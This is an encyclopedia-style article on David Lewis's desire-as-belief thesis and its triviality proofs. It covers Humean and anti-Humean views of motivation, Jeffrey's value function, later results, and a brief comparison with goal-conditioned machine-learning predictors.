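# Desire as belief: the triviality theorems and models that condition on success

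## Beliefs, desires and how decision theory measures them

According to the desire-as-belief thesis, a rational agent desires a thing exactly as strongly as it believes that the thing is good. The philosopher David Lewis put the thesis into mathematical form in 1988 in order to refute it, and philosophers have argued about the refutation ever since. The debate is rooted in an older dispute, dating back to David Hume in the eighteenth century, over whether a belief can move anyone to act without a desire. Machine-learning models that pick actions by predicting what a successful agent would do now raise a version of the same question.

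*Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) starts with a vote in a department that must choose between two job candidates, Neiss and Meane. Neiss is an old friend of one of the voters, affable, fair-minded and easy to work with. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. The voter reluctantly votes for Meane, believing that it would be good, all things considered, for Meane to get the job. On the face of it, this belief has outweighed the voter's desires to have Neiss as a colleague and to have nothing to do with Meane.

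Lewis replies on the Humean's behalf that desires can be warm or cold. The wish to have Neiss around is warm because the voter feels enthusiasm and takes pleasure in the prospect. The wish to hire the best available candidate is cold because no such feeling comes with it. But it is still a desire, and no Humean ever claimed that only warm desires can move people.

This reply needs a very broad use of the word "desire". Lewis knew that, and Piller, in *Doing What Is Best*, quotes him claiming the right to construe the word "inclusively", so that it covers every state that moves us. But if whatever moved the voter counts as a desire, neither the vote for Meane nor any other action could be a counterexample to the Humean view. The anti-Humean can also accept the broad usage and restate the challenge by claiming that some of the states that move us are beliefs about what is good, or at least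 that nobody can have such a belief without the matching desire. Both sides can then agree that the voter had a cold desire to hire the better philosopher, but they still disagree about whether a rational voter with the same belief could have lacked that desire.

### Humeans and anti-Humeans

Hume wrote that reason is "the slave of the passions". Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief II*, the sequel published in 1996, gives this a less dramatic reading. Hume allowed that some passions are calm, so "desire" is the better word, and reason, strictly speaking, is the faculty that regulates belief. Belief is therefore the slave of desire, in that people act to serve their desires and use their beliefs to work out how. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, connect the doctrine to Hume's general suspicion of necessary connections between distinct things. Belief and desire are distinct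 states of mind, so, on Hume's view, having a belief can never require having a desire, even in a perfectly rational person.

Sinhababu's *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* separates two claims in the Humean position. The first is that action always requires a desire and a belief about the means, and nothing else. The second is that reasoning can change a desire only if some desire was already among the premises. An anti-Humean who has accepted the broad use of "desire" has little reason to dispute the first claim. The Meane case tests the second. The two sides disagree about whether the voter could have reasoned from "hiring Meane would be good" to wanting Meane hired, with no prior wish to promote the good. The Humean says this is impossible because belief alone never fixes what a rational agent desires. The anti-Humean says that some beliefs do, and the usual candidates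 are beliefs about what is good or about what one has reason to do.

The word "rational" matters in both statements. Many people believe that exercise would be good for them but have no desire to do it, so the anti-Humean claim would be false as a description of ordinary psychology. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) points out that some familiarity with weakness of will would be enough to refute that psychological claim, without any decision theory. The anti-Humean claim must therefore be about what rationality requires. This makes the labels hard to apply, because Michael Smith, one of the best-known defenders of the Humean theory, allowed that rationality might require certain beliefs and desires to go together. Smith could thus call himself a Humean about motivation and still accept the view Lewis attacks. Lewis himself saw little difference between the psychological claim and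 the claim about rationality. Piller attributes this to Lewis's functionalism, the view that attitudes are what they are partly because of their rational relations to one another.

Philosophers often defend the separation of belief from desire by saying that the two have opposite *directions of fit*. The idea comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases do not match his list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if they do not match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. A desire is like the list, since the world has to change to fit it, and a belief is like the record, which has to change to fit the world. Smith tried to turn this picture into a definition, based on how each state responds to a perception with the content that *p* is false. A belief that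 *p* tends to disappear, whereas a desire that *p* tends to persist and to dispose the person to make *p* true.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that no such definition can work. Their objection concerns the perception that *p* is false, which the definition uses to tell beliefs from desires. If this perception includes believing that *p* is false, then the definition explains belief by means of belief, which is circular. If the perception is a mere appearance, the definition gives wrong answers. An experienced driver sees what look like puddles on a hot road but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Some desires also respond as the definition says beliefs do. A fair-weather fan, for example, stops wanting a team to win once it starts losing. Sobel and Copp conclude that direction of fit may be no more than a metaphor,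 though they leave open a definition based on many differences of role at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports little sign of consensus on how to explain the metaphor. It also records the suggestion that some states, called "besires", might fit in both directions.

### Credence and value

Decision theorists can leave all this open. They represent a rational agent's state of mind by two functions, one for belief and one for desire, and set rules for each. Both functions apply to propositions, which here are sets of possible worlds, or ways things could be. For example, the proposition that the department hires Meane is the set of all possible worlds in which it does.

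The function for belief is *credence*, written P. It gives each proposition a number between 0 and 1, with 1 for certainty, and it obeys the axioms of probability, so that the credences of two propositions that exclude each other add up to the credence that one or the other is true. From P one can define a conditional credence, the credence in X on the supposition that E:

P(X | E) = P(X ∧ E) / P(E)

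*Conditionalization* is the rule that an agent who learns E, and nothing more, should set the new credence in any X to the old credence in X given E, so that P_new(X) = P(X | E). Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the voter has a credence of 0.3 that Meane is quarrelsome and is waiting for a referee's letter. The voter's credence is 0.21 that Meane is quarrelsome and the letter will warn of it, and 0.14 that Meane is harmless but the letter will contain a warning anyway. The credence in a warning is then 0.21 + 0.14 = 0.35. If the letter does contain a warning, the voter's credence that Meane is quarrelsome should rise from 0.3 to 0.21/0.35 = 0.6.

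Sometimes experience makes a proposition E more likely without making it certain. For example, the voter overhears part of a conversation about the letter and becomes 80 per cent sure that the letter contains a warning. *Jeffrey conditioning* covers such cases by averaging the results of conditionalizing on E and on not-E, weighted by the new credences in E and not-E: P_new(X) = P(X | E)·P_new(E) + P(X | ¬E)·P_new(¬E).

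Richard Jeffrey, after whom the rule is named, also supplied the standard treatment of desire. His *value function*, V, gives each proposition a number for how desirable the agent finds it. A proposition such as "the department hires Meane" can come true in better and worse ways, and its value is the average of the values of those ways, each weighted by how likely it is if the proposition is true. If S₁, S₂ and so on are possibilities of which exactly one must hold, then

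V(A) = P(S₁ | A)·V(A ∧ S₁) + P(S₂ | A)·V(A ∧ S₂) + …

Let A be the proposition that the department hires Meane. The voter values hiring a harmless Meane at 0.9 and a quarrelsome one at 0.3. The department's choice is no evidence about Meane's temper, so the weights are simply the voter's probabilities that Meane is harmless or quarrelsome. Before the letter comes, these are 0.7 and 0.3, and V(A) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. If hiring Neiss has a value of 0.65, the voter prefers Meane. After the letter's warning, the weights become 0.4 and 0.6, and V(A) drops to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54, so the voter now prefers Neiss.

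The voter still cares about the same things. A harmless Meane is still worth 0.9 and a quarrelsome one 0.3, and only the credences have changed. *Supposition and Choice* follows Jeffrey in calling this a doxastic change in value, as opposed to a valuational change, in which the underlying values shift. Every Humean accepts doxastic changes. If people use their beliefs to work out how to get what they want, a belief about Meane's temper should alter how much the voter wants Meane hired. Doxastic changes are not enough for the anti-Humean, who needs a belief to settle the 0.9 and the 0.3, or needs V(A) itself to be tied to a belief about whether A is good.

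On the usual reading, which Leonard Savage suggested to Jeffrey, V(A) is the *news value* of A, or how much the agent would welcome learning that A is true. The weights in the formula suit this reading, because P(S₁ | A) is how likely S₁ is given that A is true, even if A is only a sign of S₁ and does nothing to bring it about. The theory is therefore called *evidential* decision theory. Its rival, causal decision theory, replaces these weights with others that measure what A would cause. Lewis used Jeffrey's formula even though he was a causal decision theorist. Hájek and Pettit explain that he separated the question of which action to choose, which is causal, from the question of how desirable a state of affairs is, which need not be. For example, winning a million dollars is highly desirable even for someone who can do nothing to bring it about.

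The scale of V is partly a matter of convention. Values can be negative or larger than 1, and more than one value function can represent the same agent equally well. Hájek and Pettit note that if an agent's values have an upper and a lower limit, one can rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. Credences lie in the same range, so this rescaling is needed to ask whether the strength of a desire equals the strength of a belief.

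None of these rules favours either side. Piller argues that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept the averaging rule. He gives the example of a choice between a certain sum of money and a tiny chance of a larger one. The certain sum is the better option because it is worth more on average, and one can accept this whether one thinks that money is good because people want it or that people should want it because it is good. The rules also allow people with the same credences to value outcomes very differently. A second voter who enjoys quarrels could share all of the first voter's credences and swap the values 0.9 and 0.3 without breaking any of the rules. In Hájek and Pettit's terms, the theory so far is perfectly compatible with Hume, and an anti-Humean has to add a constraint on which value functions may accompany which credence functions.

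### A predictor that assumes success

Some computer systems choose actions with what looks like a credence function and little else. Engineers collect records of situations, the actions that people or machines took in them, and the outcomes, and they train a model to predict the action from the situation and the outcome together. To use the model, they enter the outcome themselves before anything has happened, and the model produces an action of the kind that went with that outcome in the records. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, let the user enter the desired performance as a number, for instance 1 for success or 0 for failure. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, summarizes a whole family of such methods as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed". With G for the success label, the model draws its action from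 P(action | situation, G), and we can call it a *goal-conditioned predictor*. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, use the method in robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and on one occasion made espresso for 13 hours straight. Their model takes an extra input indicating how good the action is. A separate network graded the recorded actions for training, but the robot still acts on a conditional prediction that contains no term for value. Someone watching the robot make espresso would naturally say that it wants to make coffee. A Humean will ask where in the system that desire is, and an anti-Humean may wonder whether a prediction about success has replaced it.

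## The thesis that desiring something is believing it good

To judge whether a prediction about success could take the place of a desire, it helps to have an exact statement of the older claim that a belief about goodness could. Lewis supplied one on the anti-Humean's behalf. He supposed that every proposition A has a partner, Å (pronounced "A-halo"), such that a rational agent desires A exactly as strongly as the agent believes Å:

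V(A) = P(Å)

Å is naturally read as saying that it would be good if A were true, although Hájek and Pettit point out that the formula doesn't require this reading. In the hiring example, the voter gave Meane's appointment a value of 0.72. If the thesis is true, a rational voter must also be 72 per cent confident that it would be good for the department to hire Meane. When the referee's letter lowers the value to 0.54, this confidence must fall to 54 per cent.

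The formula contains four variables, and it makes no definite claim until one says what each of them covers and in what order. Hájek and Pettit spell it out along these lines:

For every proposition A, there is a proposition Å such that, for every rational agent's credence function P and value function V, V(A) = P(Å).

Lewis's 1996 wording covered every credence function but did not mention value functions. Hájek and Pettit add them because decision theorists derive both functions together from an agent's preferences. The thesis specifies Å before the agent, so the same proposition has to serve for everyone. Some anti-Humeans prefer a version in which what "good" means depends on who is judging, and their proposal needs separate treatment.

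With Å fixed, an agent's credences determine all of the agent's values. If two voters have the same credence in every proposition, they have the same credence in Å, so they must give A the same value, and the same holds for every other proposition. This rules out the quarrel-loving voter of the earlier example, who had the same credences as the first voter but different values. An anti-Humean who accepts the thesis has to say that one of the two voters is irrational, or that they disagree about something after all, presumably about whether a quarrelsome colleague would be a good thing.

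### Fitting desire to the scale of belief

Since credences lie between 0 and 1, Hájek and Pettit restrict the thesis to agents whose values can be fitted to the same scale. But the choice of scale is partly arbitrary. If we stretch the voter's scale to run from −10 to 10, Meane's appointment has a value of 0.72 × 20 − 10 = 4.4, which cannot equal any credence. The problem remains even if the values stay between 0 and 1. Halving all of the voter's values leaves the preferences unchanged but gives Meane's appointment a value of 0.36, and the voter's credence that it would be good cannot equal both 0.72 and 0.36. In Jeffrey's theory, preferences do not fully determine even the credences, since one can raise an agent's credences in attractive propositions, lower them in unattractive ones and adjust the values so that every preference stays the same. Hájek and Pettit compare the desire-as-belief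 equation with the fact that water freezes at 0 degrees, which is true only on a suitable scale. An agent who satisfies the equation on one representation does not satisfy it on some others that are equally accurate.

The thesis still has content, because it covers all propositions at once and has to stay true as the agent learns new things. Choosing the scale's zero point and unit can make the equation true for two propositions, as long as the agent prefers the one with the more credible halo. Hájek and Pettit add that Lewis's refutation would still apply if the thesis claimed only near-equality or proportionality.

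It is natural to give a value of 1 to whatever the agent is certain is good and 0 to whatever the agent is certain is not good. The odd consequence is that the strength of a desire reflects how confident the agent is that a thing is good, not how good the agent thinks it is. Someone who is certain that a cup of tea and a cure for malaria would both be good has to desire them equally. In *Doing What Is Best*, Piller compares being sure that his phone works only half the time with thinking there is an even chance that it works perfectly. The simple equation can represent the second case but not the first. Piller treats this as a harmless simplification, since Lewis's proof also works with degrees of goodness.

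### Identity, necessary connection and rational requirement

An equation between two numbers doesn't settle how the belief and the desire are related. Lewis's anti-Humean could claim that some desires are beliefs, so that wanting Meane hired and believing it would be good are the same state. More cautiously, the anti-Humean could claim that the belief and the desire are two states but that nobody can have the belief without the desire. Lewis thought the difference mattered little. Hájek and Pettit quote him as saying that one may speak of necessary connections, beliefs that function as if they were desires, or states with a double role, and that he takes these descriptions to be equivalent.

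A weaker claim is that rationality requires people's desires to match their beliefs about what is good. People can then believe something is good without desiring it, but they are making a mistake, much as people do when they believe both a statement and its negation. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson read the thesis this way in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, and they credit Ruth Weintraub with observing that it would otherwise be uninteresting. Ordinary weakness of will counts against the identity claim and the necessary connection, as it did against the psychological claim.

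On this reading, a Humean such as Smith can accept the thesis and still hold that the belief and the desire are separate states and that only the desire moves anyone to act. An anti-Humean can reject the equation and look for another link between desires and beliefs about the good.

If the belief and the desire are one state, nobody can have one without the other, and if nobody can, then no rational person can. A proof that rational agents cannot satisfy the equation therefore counts against all three claims, whereas a weak-willed smoker is a counterexample only to the identity claim and the necessary connection. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests that an anti-Humean might reply that the refutation applies only to "hyper-idealised rational agents". But an anti-Humean who then defends the thesis only for ordinary people has to deal with weakness of will again.

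### Reasons, niceness and the guise of the good

In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Alex Gregory defends the view that to desire to do something is just to believe that one has a normative reason to do it, meaning that something counts in favour of doing it. He thinks this view can account for weakness of will. His example is a smoker called Sally, who knows she has very good reasons to quit but goes on smoking. Gregory holds that Sally does desire to quit but lacks the motivation. She would say she preferred to stop if someone asked her, and this is why her situation is so frustrating. Desires have the power to motivate, just as beer has the power to inebriate, but these powers don't always take effect.

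Gregory also calls his view "desire as belief", but it differs from Lewis's thesis. It identifies desires with beliefs for everyone, rational or not. It covers only desires to act, although Gregory assumes it could extend to other desires. The beliefs are about reasons, which need not be moral, and he says that both reasons and desires vary in strength. This suggests matching a strong desire with a belief in a strong reason, whereas Lewis's equation matches it with a strong belief. Gregory leaves Lewis's objection for another occasion.

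His defence of Sally would not be enough to save the equation. She may have some desire to quit, but the equation requires that desire to have exactly the right strength. If we infer her values from her choices, she values smoking more, even though she is more confident that quitting would be good. If we infer them from what she says she prefers, her values might still match her beliefs. Whether Sally is a counterexample therefore depends partly on how we measure desire, which the equation does not specify.

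In Gregory's favour, his view explains why desires respond to evidence. Someone offered a spare plane ticket to China will decide whether they want it by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather. He answers the objection that desire and belief have opposite directions of fit by arguing that a single state can have both, as long as they concern different propositions. Sally's state represents it as true that she has a reason to quit, and represents her quitting as something to be made true. Gregory deals with hunger, which seems a harder case because it simply comes over people, by separating the feeling of hunger from the desire to eat. Someone on a religious fast can feel hungry without wanting to eat, and a polite guest can want to eat without feeling hungry.

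Humberstone (1987), in *Wanting as Believing*, is more concerned with what the belief should be about. He denies that wanting something is believing that it ought to happen or is morally good, because people can want things without believing either. He also denies that it is believing that one will be happy if the thing happens. He borrows J. Gosling's case of an ailing parent who gives up many pleasures so that the children can have an expensive education after the parent's death. The parent wants the children to do well but does not expect to be alive to enjoy it. Humberstone suggests that someone who wants a thing believes a proposition that can be read as "it would be nice if" the thing were true, as long as this is not a prediction about anyone's feelings.

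One attraction of this analysis is grammatical. Humberstone cites Daniel Dennett's example of Tom, who thinks there is a bogey man in his bedroom and wishes he would go away. It is hard to say whom the wish is about, since there is no bogey man. If wishing is a kind of believing, the whole sentence can report a single belief, that there is a bogey man in the bedroom and that it would be nice if he went away. This argument does not depend on decision theory, and one could accept it without assigning numbers to anything. Still, "it would be nice if A" is an obvious candidate for Å, and anyone who measured the strength of a desire by the strength of that belief would again be committed to Lewis's equation.

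An older doctrine is that people desire things only "under the guise of the good", meaning that they see something good in whatever they want. This goes from desire to evaluation, whereas Lewis's anti-Humean infers a desire from a belief about the good. The equation implies a connection both ways. A counterexample to the guise of the good would be someone who wants a thing and sees nothing good in it, not someone who thinks exercise would be good but does not want to do it. Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, thinks there are plenty of people who want things they see nothing good in, and complains that philosophers have left out agents who are "disaffected, refractory, silly, satanic, or punk".

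Velleman traces the doctrine to the wish to treat acting on a desire as a kind of inference. He discusses Donald Davidson's example of a cook who adds sage to a stew to improve the taste. "Sage will improve the taste" and "I improve the taste" do not together give the cook a reason to add sage. Davidson therefore expresses the desire as the value judgement that it is desirable to improve the taste, which does give the cook a reason when combined with the first premise. Velleman objects that young children want things long before they have the concept of something being worth wanting, so their desires cannot consist in judgements that use that concept.

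A defender can reply that to desire something is to regard it *as good*, without having any belief that contains the word "good". Similarly, to believe that it is raining is to regard this as true without holding a further belief that "it is raining" is true, which would in turn need another belief about its truth, and so on without end. Velleman considers this version an improvement but still rejects it, because in his view regarding something as to be brought about is not yet judging that it is worth bringing about. The version also lies outside Lewis's formula, because the goodness is no longer part of any proposition and there is no Å for the agent to have a credence in. A similar point applies to Graham Oddie's view that desires are experiences of value, since an experience of value might be evidence for a belief about value without being one. In a review with the same title as Oddie's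 book, *Value, Reality and Desire*, Chappell (2007) describes his view as part of a robust moral realism.

### What is at stake

Lewis believed that the desire-as-belief thesis, if true, would vindicate objective ethics. If desiring things necessarily went with believing certain propositions, some of those propositions would presumably be true, and the true ones would be objective truths about what is good. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this does not follow, because every proposition of the form "A is good" might be false. The thesis would then have the strange consequence that a rational agent who knew the truth about value would have a credence of 0 in all of them, would give everything a value of 0, and so would desire nothing.

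Oddie argued in 1994 that moral realists have a special reason to want the thesis to be true. If moral judgements are beliefs, an ideal agent would want whatever they believed to be good. If there are also objective moral truths, an ideal agent's moral beliefs would all be true, so the agent would want only what is good. But if Lewis is right, no rational agent can keep their desires in line with their moral beliefs in this way. The realist would have to accept that ideal agents either are irrational or have desires that conflict with their moral beliefs. Hájek and Pettit quote Oddie as saying that Lewis's result, if sound, would come as close to a reductio of realism about value as any argument could. Oddie denied that it was sound. Hájek and Pettit accept the result but think that some forms of realism survive it.

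The argument is a problem not only for realists but also for many subjectivists, who hold that value depends on what people want. Bradley and Stefánsson observe that Å could also be the proposition that A would satisfy the agent's own considered desires. Many subjectivists would like an ideal agent's desires to match beliefs of this kind. Lewis's proofs do not depend on what Å means, so these subjectivists would also have to give up either the match or the rationality of their ideal agents.

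Lewis's proof needs some uncertainty about Å, so a subjectivist might try to avoid its conclusion by denying that rational agents are ever uncertain about what would satisfy their desires. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge this possibility. But if every Å has a credence of 0 or 1, anyone who keeps the simple equation must accept that every desire has a strength of 0 or 1. A voter could not then value Meane's appointment at 0.72. It is also hard to believe that even a very rational person always knows, say, whether moving to the country would satisfy them.

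In *Doing What Is Best*, Piller takes the same thought further. Rational egoists hold that people should want what they believe is good for themselves. Decision theorists can define the best option as the one with the highest expected utility, and hold that rational people want what they believe is best in that sense. Even a Humean must accept that rational people who believe their reasons favour an option are motivated to take it. If Lewis had shown that no belief can rationally require a desire, all of these theories would be wrong, so Piller concludes that Lewis's argument must contain a mistake. But Piller explains his own principle in terms of all-or-nothing belief, while Lewis attacked an exact equality between degrees of desire and degrees of belief. A rational person could want whatever they believe to be best even if the strength of the desire never equalled any degree of belief.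 Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that neither Humeans nor anti-Humeans need the equality, and that both should say that a rational person desires things in proportion to how good they expect them to be.

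## The proofs that the thesis collapses

It is easy to match a rational agent's values at any one moment with credences in a suitable set of propositions. But V(A) and P(Å) respond differently to new evidence, so the match can fail when the agent learns something. Lewis published two proofs that, outside trivial cases, some possible evidence will make them unequal. The 1988 proof is algebraic, and Hájek and Pettit quote his later opinion that it was "needlessly complicated". The 1996 proof takes only a few lines.

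### How learning breaks the equation

Suppose that V(A) = P(Å) for every rational agent, as the thesis requires. Now let one such agent learn A and nothing else, and write P_A and V_A for the new credences and values. The equation must still hold. By conditionalization, the new credence in Å is the old credence in Å given A:

V_A(A) = P_A(Å) = P(Å | A)

The proof also needs a premise called *Invariance*, which is that learning A leaves the value of A unchanged:

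V_A(A) = V(A)

It follows that V(A) = P(Å | A). But V(A) is also equal to P(Å), so

P(Å | A) = P(Å)

This result is called *Independence*. It means that the agent's confidence that A would be good cannot depend on whether A is true.

Invariance is plausible because the weights in V(A) are already conditional on A, so learning A doesn't change them. The value could change only if the agent came to see some fully described outcome as better or worse. Bradley and Stefánsson reject the premise in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*. Campbell (2017) also thinks the refutation unsound, and argues in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that Lewis's own principles disprove one of its assumptions.

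Independence is coherent in itself. Suppose the voter has a credence of 1/2 that the department will hire Meane (A) and 1/2 that hiring him would be good (Å), and regards the two as unrelated. Each of the four combinations of A or not-A with Å or not-Å then has a credence of 1/4, so P(Å | A) = P(Å) = 1/2.

A trustworthy colleague, who knows what the department will do and what Meane is like, now remarks, "If they turn Meane down, they'll be making a mistake." The voter takes this to rule out only the combination in which the department turns Meane down and hiring him would not have been good, and so learns "A or Å". The three remaining combinations now have credence 1/3 each. Two of them include Å, so P(Å) has risen to 2/3. Two include A, but only one of those also includes Å, so P(Å | A) is still 1/2. The thesis implies that V(A) is now 2/3, but the thesis and Invariance together imply that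 it is 1/2.

The colleague's remark is about what happens if the department turns Meane down, so it gives the voter no information about how things would go if the department hired him. The remark therefore leaves V(A) unchanged, because V(A) depends only on how things would go if he were hired. But it raises P(Å), the voter's overall probability that hiring Meane would be good.

Ruling out any of the other three combinations would also have broken Independence. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) uses the evidence that A and Å are not both true, which in this example means "If they hire Meane, it will be a mistake." The table gives the voter's credences after each of four possible remarks. In every row, V(A) would have to equal both numbers.

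| The colleague's remark | Combination it rules out | P(Å) | P(Å given A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If they turn Meane down, it will be a mistake" | not-A and not-Å | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "If they hire Meane, it will be a mistake" | A and Å | 1/3 | 0 |
| "If they hire Meane, it will be a good thing" | A and not-Å | 2/3 | 1 |
| "If they turn Meane down, they'll be right" | not-A and Å | 1/3 | 1/2 |

### Who can still satisfy the thesis

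The contradiction arises for any agent who is uncertain about both A and Å. An agent who satisfies the thesis and is unsure whether A is true must therefore be certain either that A would be good or that it would not. P(Å) is then 1 or 0, and so is V(A). Such an agent must give a value of exactly 0 or 1 to everything they are unsure of.

This leaves almost no room for preferences. Suppose the department might hire Meane, Neiss or nobody, and the voter gives some credence to each outcome. Suppose also that the voter values hiring Meane at 1 and hiring Neiss at 0. The voter is unsure whether the department will hire either of them, so the proposition that it will must also have a value of 0 or 1. But that value is a weighted average of 1 and 0 with both weights positive, so it must lie strictly between them. The voter must therefore value hiring Meane and hiring Neiss equally. The same argument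 applies to hiring Meane and hiring nobody, so the voter cannot prefer any of the three outcomes to another.

The title of a short paper by Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi (1995), *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*, states this kind of conclusion. "Opinionation" here means certainty. An agent with only two possibilities left open can still prefer one to the other, but must be certain whether each is good. Hájek and Pettit call anyone who adheres to the thesis "epistemically paralysed", because such a person cannot change their mind by the usual rules.

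Weakening the thesis to require only that V(A) be within some fixed margin of P(Å) does not help the anti-Humean much. By the same reasoning as before, V(A) would also have to be within that margin of P(Å | A), so P(Å) and P(Å | A) could never differ by more than twice the margin. Suppose the voter has a credence of 0.01 that the department will hire Meane and 0.1 that it would be good, and again treats the questions as unrelated. After the remark that turning Meane down would be a mistake, P(Å) rises to 0.1/0.109, or about 0.92, while P(Å | A) is still 0.1. The margin would therefore have to be at least 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too large to count as near-equality.

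Making desire proportional to belief does not avoid the problem either. If V(A) = k·P(Å) for some fixed positive number k, then Invariance implies that k·P(Å) = k·P(Å | A), and dividing by k gives Independence again. The same happens with any fixed rule that matches stronger beliefs with stronger desires, because two credences that yield the same value must be equal.

### The 1988 proof

The evidence in the 1996 proof is arguably peculiar, because people rarely learn exactly "A or Å", which combines a fact about the department with a judgement about value. Bradley and List show that Independence can still hold if an agent treats factual and evaluative questions as independent and learns only facts. But the referee's letter was evidence about a fact, Meane's temper, and the thesis requires it to lower the voter's credence in Å. Bradley and List think the least objectionable version of the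 thesis covers only fully specific descriptions of the facts. That version no longer implies that the voter's desire to hire Meane must match a belief that doing so would be good.

Lewis had already faced similar complaints about evidence in a debate about conditional sentences. In *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* (1986), he concedes that not just any proposition could be someone's total evidence. He also considers the objection that evidence should never make anyone completely certain. On this objection, people who conditionalize on their evidence will bet at any odds that they have not misread it, and once they give a possibility a credence of 0, no later evidence can raise it. Lewis thinks that ideally rational agents should conditionalize anyway, because they never misread their evidence. If they hedged, someone could take their money by selling them insurance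 against mistakes they never make. But he agrees that ordinary people should stop short of certainty, as Jeffrey conditioning allows.

The 1988 proof uses Jeffrey conditioning, and the evidence can be an ordinary fact. Let E be the proposition that the department is choosing on merit alone, and let x be the voter's credence in E, which goes up and down with the gossip. The voter's conditional credences given E and given not-E stay fixed throughout. The credence in Å is then

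P_x(Å) = x·P(Å | E) + (1 − x)·P(Å | ¬E)

This is a linear function of x, so its graph is a straight line. The value of A follows a different formula:

V_x(A) = [x·P(A | E)·V(A ∧ E) + (1 − x)·P(A | ¬E)·V(A ∧ ¬E)] / [x·P(A | E) + (1 − x)·P(A | ¬E)]

The denominator is the voter's credence that the department will hire Meane. It appears because V(A) is an average over only the possibilities in which A is true. The gossip changes both the numerator and the denominator, so V(A) is a quotient of two linear functions and its graph is usually a curve.

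Suppose the department has a probability of 0.8 of hiring Meane if it chooses on merit, and 0.2 if it doesn't. The voter values hiring Meane on merit at 1 and hiring him for any other reason at 0. The formula simplifies to V_x(A) = 4x/(1 + 3x), so the value of hiring Meane is about 0.57 when x is 0.25 and about 0.92 when x is 0.75. P(Å) is linear in x, so if the thesis holds at both of these points, P(Å) must be about 0.75 when x is 0.5. But the value of hiring Meane at that point is 0.8. A different choice of Å could make the line meet the curve elsewhere, but a straight line can meet this curve at most twice, so the thesis must fail for some level of confidence in E.

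There are exceptions. If E makes no difference to how likely the department is to hire Meane, the denominator is constant and V(A) follows a straight line too. If hiring Meane is equally valuable with or without E, V(A) does not change at all. The thesis survives in general only if every piece of evidence is irrelevant to every proposition in one of these ways. As Bradley and Stefánsson point out, the proof still relies on some form of Invariance, since it assumes that the values of fully specific possibilities stay fixed. But it does not require anyone to learn something odd or become certain of anything.

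### Later results

Several later results show that small changes to the thesis or to the rules do not remove the difficulty. In *Supposition and Choice*, John Collins considers a version in which goodness comes in degrees and an agent desires A to degree x exactly when the agent is certain that A is good to degree x. His argument against it does not depend on how agents update their beliefs. Suppose the voter thinks it equally likely that hiring Meane would be good to degree 0.9 and to degree 0.1. Averaging gives the appointment a value of 0.5, so the voter should be certain that it is good to degree 0.5, but the voter is certain that it is not. On this version, rational people could never be unsure how good anything is.

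*David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* proves a stronger version of Lewis's 1996 result. Bradley and Stefánsson don't assume Invariance, but they still refute every version of the thesis with only two levels of goodness. The simple equation is one of these versions, so even someone who agrees with them that Lewis's argument fails needs to replace the equation with a thesis that allows several levels.

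Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, derive an absurdity from the equation in a different way. Learning "A or B" leaves V(A) unchanged, because it only removes some of the ways for A to be false. If the thesis is true, learning "A or B" must also leave P(Å) unchanged, whatever B is. But when B is Å itself, learning "A or Å" raises the credence in Å, unless the agent was already certain of "A or Å" or gave Å no credence at all. So an agent who gave Å some credence must already have been certain that either A is true or A would be good. Russell and Hawthorne call this the Pessimistic Conclusion, since it implies that whatever is not good must be the case. A voter who learned that Meane would be a bad appointment would have to conclude that the department was going to hire him.

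Russell and Hawthorne also consider a principle that does not put beliefs and desires on the same scale. If someone learns that A is better than B, it seems they should desire A more than B. Suppose someone learns that they will receive a million dollars and have a pleasant lunch, and then learns that the million dollars is better than the lunch. They are already certain of both events, so the value of each is the value of how they expect things to be overall. The two values are therefore equal, contrary to the principle. Keeping the principle requires saying that if the million dollars is better than the lunch, the person cannot get both.

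Restricting the principle to things that people are still unsure of would block the lunch proof, which depends on the person being certain of both events. It would not save Lewis's equation, because the voter who learns "A or Å" is still unsure whether the department will hire Meane, and yet V(A) no longer equals P(Å).

The only premises about learning in the proof about the lunch are that the order in which one learns two things doesn't matter (*Commutativity*) and that learning the same thing twice is no different from learning it once (*Idempotence*). Neither premise involves numerical credences, so replacing conditionalization with another rule blocks the proof only if the new rule violates at least one of them. The argument against Lewis's own equation also requires that one can join Å to other propositions with "or".

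Lewis's opponents could also give up degrees of belief. But Collins (1988), in *Belief, Desire, and Revision*, had already shown that a version of the thesis for all-or-nothing belief conflicts with plausible rules for revising such beliefs, though these rules may be easier to dispute than conditionalization. Russell and Hawthorne discuss a similar all-or-nothing result about conditionals, by Peter Gärdenfors, and find that its assumptions are inconsistent with Commutativity.

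They think the most promising way to keep principles like the one about "better" is to reject Commutativity for evaluative claims. They model this on the word "might". Someone can accept that it might be raining and then learn that it isn't, but cannot do so in the reverse order. On the theory they describe, "It might be raining" tests whether the hearer's beliefs allow for rain, and does not rule out any possible worlds. "A is better than B" could similarly test whether the hearer currently values A more than B. But it would then no longer pick out a fixed set of worlds in which A really is better, so this would be little help to an anti-Humean who wanted desires to match beliefs about objective facts.

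### The same result for conditionals

Lewis's proofs about desire resemble his earlier result about sentences of the form "if A, then B". Robert Stalnaker had proposed that a rational person's credence in such a sentence should always equal P(B | A). On this view, if someone's credence that a die will land on six, given that it lands on an even number, is 1/3, their credence in "If it lands on an even number, it will land on six" should also be 1/3.

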